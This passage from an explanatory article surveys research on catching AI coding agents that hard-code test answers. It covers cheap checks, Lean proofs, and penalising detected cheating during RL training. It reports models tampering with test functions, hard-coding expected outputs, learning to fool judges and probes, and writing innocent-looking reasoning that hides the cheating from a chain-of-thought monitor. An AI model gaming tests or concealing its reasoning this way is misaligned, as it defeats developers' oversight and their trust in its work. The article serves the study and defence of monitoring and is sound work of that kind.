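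After that, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least compute. For example, *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* trained a tiny model on sums with a flawed answer checker, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise cheating. The probe was almost perfect but nearly useless, because the model cheated by copying a number from the question, which a one-line text search could find.

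| Check | Cost per program | What an alarm proves |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the test files with an untouched copy | Almost nothing | The test files changed |
| Searching for constants shared with the tests | Almost nothing | Nothing by itself, but it gives a reason to look closer |
| Fresh tests and changed inputs | Running time, plus a source of right answers | The program is wrong, if the expected answer is right |
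| LLM judge | One or more model calls | Nothing by itself, but it points to lines worth reading |
| Auditing agent that writes witness tests | About $9 in TestJack | The program is wrong, if the task requires the tested behaviour |

None of these alarms proves that an agent stored an answer on purpose, but a tester doesn't need that proof to reject a program, because a valid witness test is enough.

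The checks are also more useful in sequence than as separate votes. In Program D, the constants shared with the tests might be a coincidence, but they give the tester a reason to try inputs near 1000, and the wrong answer at 999 shows that they are not. A judge's complaint about a particular line can guide the next test in the same way. If no test fails, as with the correct sieve that starts with a prefilled cache, the tester has odd code but no proof of a fault, and a person has to decide whether to accept it.

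If the expensive checks run only on flagged programs, they can't catch hard-coded programs that the cheap check missed. If a cheap check catches 60% of hard-coded programs and an audit confirms 90% of those, together they find only 54%. Also running the full audit on a random sample of unflagged programs would show what the cheap check misses. If 299 such audits found nothing, it would be unlikely that 1% or more of the unflagged programs were hard-coded, assuming the audit itself rarely misses. At $9 each, these audits would cost about $2,700, which seems worthwhile given how little anyone knows about missed cases.

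### Formal proof

These checks look for faults, so a program that passes them all may still have one. A formal proof instead shows that a program meets its specification on every allowed input. The author writes the specification in a precise mathematical language and supplies a proof. A small, trusted program called a proof checker then verifies each step.

Programs B, C and D don't meet the prime-counting specification, so nobody can prove that they do. Hashing the inputs or obfuscating the code doesn't help them pass a check that requires such a proof, because the tester never has to find the stored answers. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because verifying a finished proof is routine.

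The drawback is that proofs take work to produce. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, measured how often models could produce them in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 the specifications of 342 small functions from the Verina and VeriBench collections. Each model wrote a program and ran it against the tests. If the program passed, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

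| Model and collection | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | No proof either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 (80%) |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 (74%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 (98%) |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 (98%) |

Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, so the last column measures how hard proofs were for these models, not how often their code was wrong. Both models are now old, and current ones would very likely prove far more. But these were short, self-contained functions, and a proof about a large application with files, users and a network takes much more work.

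A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. In one case study, Amrollahi and colleagues specified a filter for derangements, which are reorderings of a list that leave no item in its original place. Their specification required every list the filter accepts to be a derangement. This requirement exposed a real bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, but a filter that rejects every list would also meet it. The researchers left this gap deliberately because they wanted to capture one bug. In a specification meant to be complete, the same gap would let a useless program pass with a valid proof.

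The specification may also describe an idealised program. For almost a decade, Java's standard binary search failed on very large arrays because the sum of two positions could exceed the largest value an integer could hold. A proof that treated integers as unlimited would have missed the bug.

Someone therefore has to read the specification, and it should not be the agent that wrote the program. Amrollahi and colleagues want human experts to review specifications when a benchmark is built, so that every later model can use them. Their specifications for six known bugs had a median length of 28 lines, but they chose those six from about 20 attempts, and each specification covers only one property of the code.

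### Adding a detector to the training reward

A developer who can detect hard-coding after training will want to use the detector during training too, so that the model learns not to hard-code answers. *Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, tested this on a small model, Qwen3-4B, with programming problems from LeetCode.

The problems contained a loophole. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, and a program could replace that function by defining its own with the same name. This is tampering with the tests, although some of the replacement functions checked a few hard-coded answers. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without a safeguard, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps, and the trained models exploited it 79% of the time.

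The researchers added a detector and used its results in one of two ways. A penalty subtracted as many points from a flagged answer as a correct answer earned. Screening removed flagged answers from the batch, so the model learned nothing from them. The researchers tried each method with several detectors, in three training runs apiece.

With a perfect detector, exploits fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. A judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time during training. Using it for the penalty still prevented most of the cheating, but two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to cheat. Both uses also made the models worse at programming, because the judge flagged so many honest answers.

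A penalty can fail even when the detector is right 90% of the time. An answer that passed earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting. A cheating answer therefore earned 0.5 points when the detector caught it and 3.5 when it didn't:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned at most 0.5, so cheating still earned more than failing honestly. Whether cheating also earned more than an honest attempt depends on how often the model succeeds. If the detector also wrongly penalises one honest answer in ten, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 3s + 0.2 points on average, which exceeds the 0.8 from cheating only when s is above 20%. On harder problems, the model earns more by cheating. A larger penalty would change this, but it would also punish honest answers more when the detector wrongly flagged them.

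### Training that teaches concealment

In the runs that learned to cheat despite a detector, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. That suggested the models were learning to fool it, but three runs per method were too few to be sure.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the experiment with ten runs per method and longer training. In most runs with an ordinary judge or probe in the reward, the model still learned to cheat. The models changed how they wrote their answers, or even their internal activity, in ways that lowered the detector's score while they continued to cheat. They did this without being told to, because answers that the detector missed received higher rewards.

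The researchers also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but a real detector repeats the same kinds of mistake, which the model can learn to exploit. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once a model trains against it.

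Training with a judge may also make combining checks less useful. In the first three runs with a judge based on Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that were not used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same answers, though the estimates are rough. Judges that made fairly independent mistakes before training might therefore miss the same programs afterwards.

A probe used as a training penalty probably works best when it has been trained on examples of the exact loophole. In 2025, a probe trained this way stopped the cheating completely, while in 2026 similar probes trained on other data mostly failed. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from their own environment, it worked well. On new runs, however, the model's internal activity still shifted away from what the probe could detect, even though the cheating didn't break out. A developer who has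 hundreds of examples of a loophole can also usually just close it instead of training a probe.

Stronger judges held up better, and easier problems reduced cheating from all of the runs to 60% of them, even without a detector. Weak penalties had little effect, while very strong ones sometimes taught the model to give only wrong answers that the probe did not flag. With a better judge, a lower threshold for raising alarms and easier problems, the researchers removed nearly all the excess cheating in two other environments, one on medical advice and one on short biographies. These results all come from one small model, so larger models might behave differently.

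### Reasoning that hides stored answers

The experiment closest to hard-coding is in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). It gave the model Qwen2.5-7B simple Python tasks, each with two visible tests and one hidden test. The reward depended only on the visible tests, so hard-coding the two expected answers earned as much reward as solving the task. The researchers first showed the model some examples of hard-coding so that it would try both approaches.

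They then added a second model as a monitor. It read the first model's written reasoning, but not its code, and gave extra reward if the reasoning looked honest. Hard-coding became less common for about 400 steps, then returned. The written reasoning still described a genuine solution, and the monitor accepted it.

Anwar and colleagues countered this with a reward for reasoning that matches the output. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, each with its own reasoning. The extra reward for one answer is based on

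log P(program | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(program | reasoning) over all 16)

where P is the probability that the model would write that program after that reasoning. Suppose the program is a lookup table. If its reasoning describes a sieve, like the reasoning in most of the other answers, the table is no more likely after its own reasoning than after theirs, and the reward is near zero. If the reasoning openly plans to store the answers, the reward is higher. A model that wants both this reward and the monitor's approval does best by reasoning honestly and then writing the program it described.

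With this addition, the model stopped hard-coding during training, and the monitor stayed accurate. In a third environment, where the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, the addition reduced cheating but didn't stop it. The model cheated by writing trivial statements that Lean accepts but that are unrelated to the original, which is the danger of letting a model write its own specification.

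In the same study's mathematics and Lean environments, the written reasoning stopped revealing the cheating even when no monitor was part of the reward. This should worry anyone who relies on written reasoning, because keeping a monitor out of training evidently doesn't remove every cause of concealment.

### The case for keeping some checks out of training

If a developer trains against a detector and its alarms become rarer, the model may be hard-coding less or hiding the stored answers better. The detector can't show which, but a check that wasn't used in training might, if it relies on different evidence from the detector's. The evidence needs to differ because the judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training also lost accuracy. For a judge that reads code, a natural second check would be a set of fresh tests.

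The argument for using some detectors in training is that if a developer withholds them all, training keeps rewarding the hard-coding that gets through, and the model does it more often. Fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, can also teach it to hard-code. *Countdown-Code* found that models learned to reward hack when as few as 1% of the examples were reward hacks, and that later reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task.

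A reasonable compromise is to choose checks for training by what a model must do to satisfy them. A program has to be right on more inputs to pass fresh random tests, so the easiest way to score well is usually to solve the problem. The same is true of a proof against a specification that someone else wrote. A program only has to appear not to hard-code answers to satisfy a judge, a probe or a search for constants. It therefore seems better to use tests and proofs in the reward and keep most of the other checks for measuring the result.

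Detectors can also help without contributing to the reward. When one finds a hard-coded program, the developer can repair the weak test that accepted it, which removes the incentive for later attempts. Detectors can filter fine-tuning examples too. If 5% of the examples are hard-coded and a filter catches 90% of those, about 0.5% remain. That is below the level in *Countdown-Code*, but there is no evidence that 0.5% is safe, and the remaining examples are the ones the filter can't detect.

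Like held-out tests, a withheld check becomes less reliable if a developer repeatedly chooses models by their score on it. Developers could use one set of checks for these routine comparisons and keep another for deciding whether to release a model.
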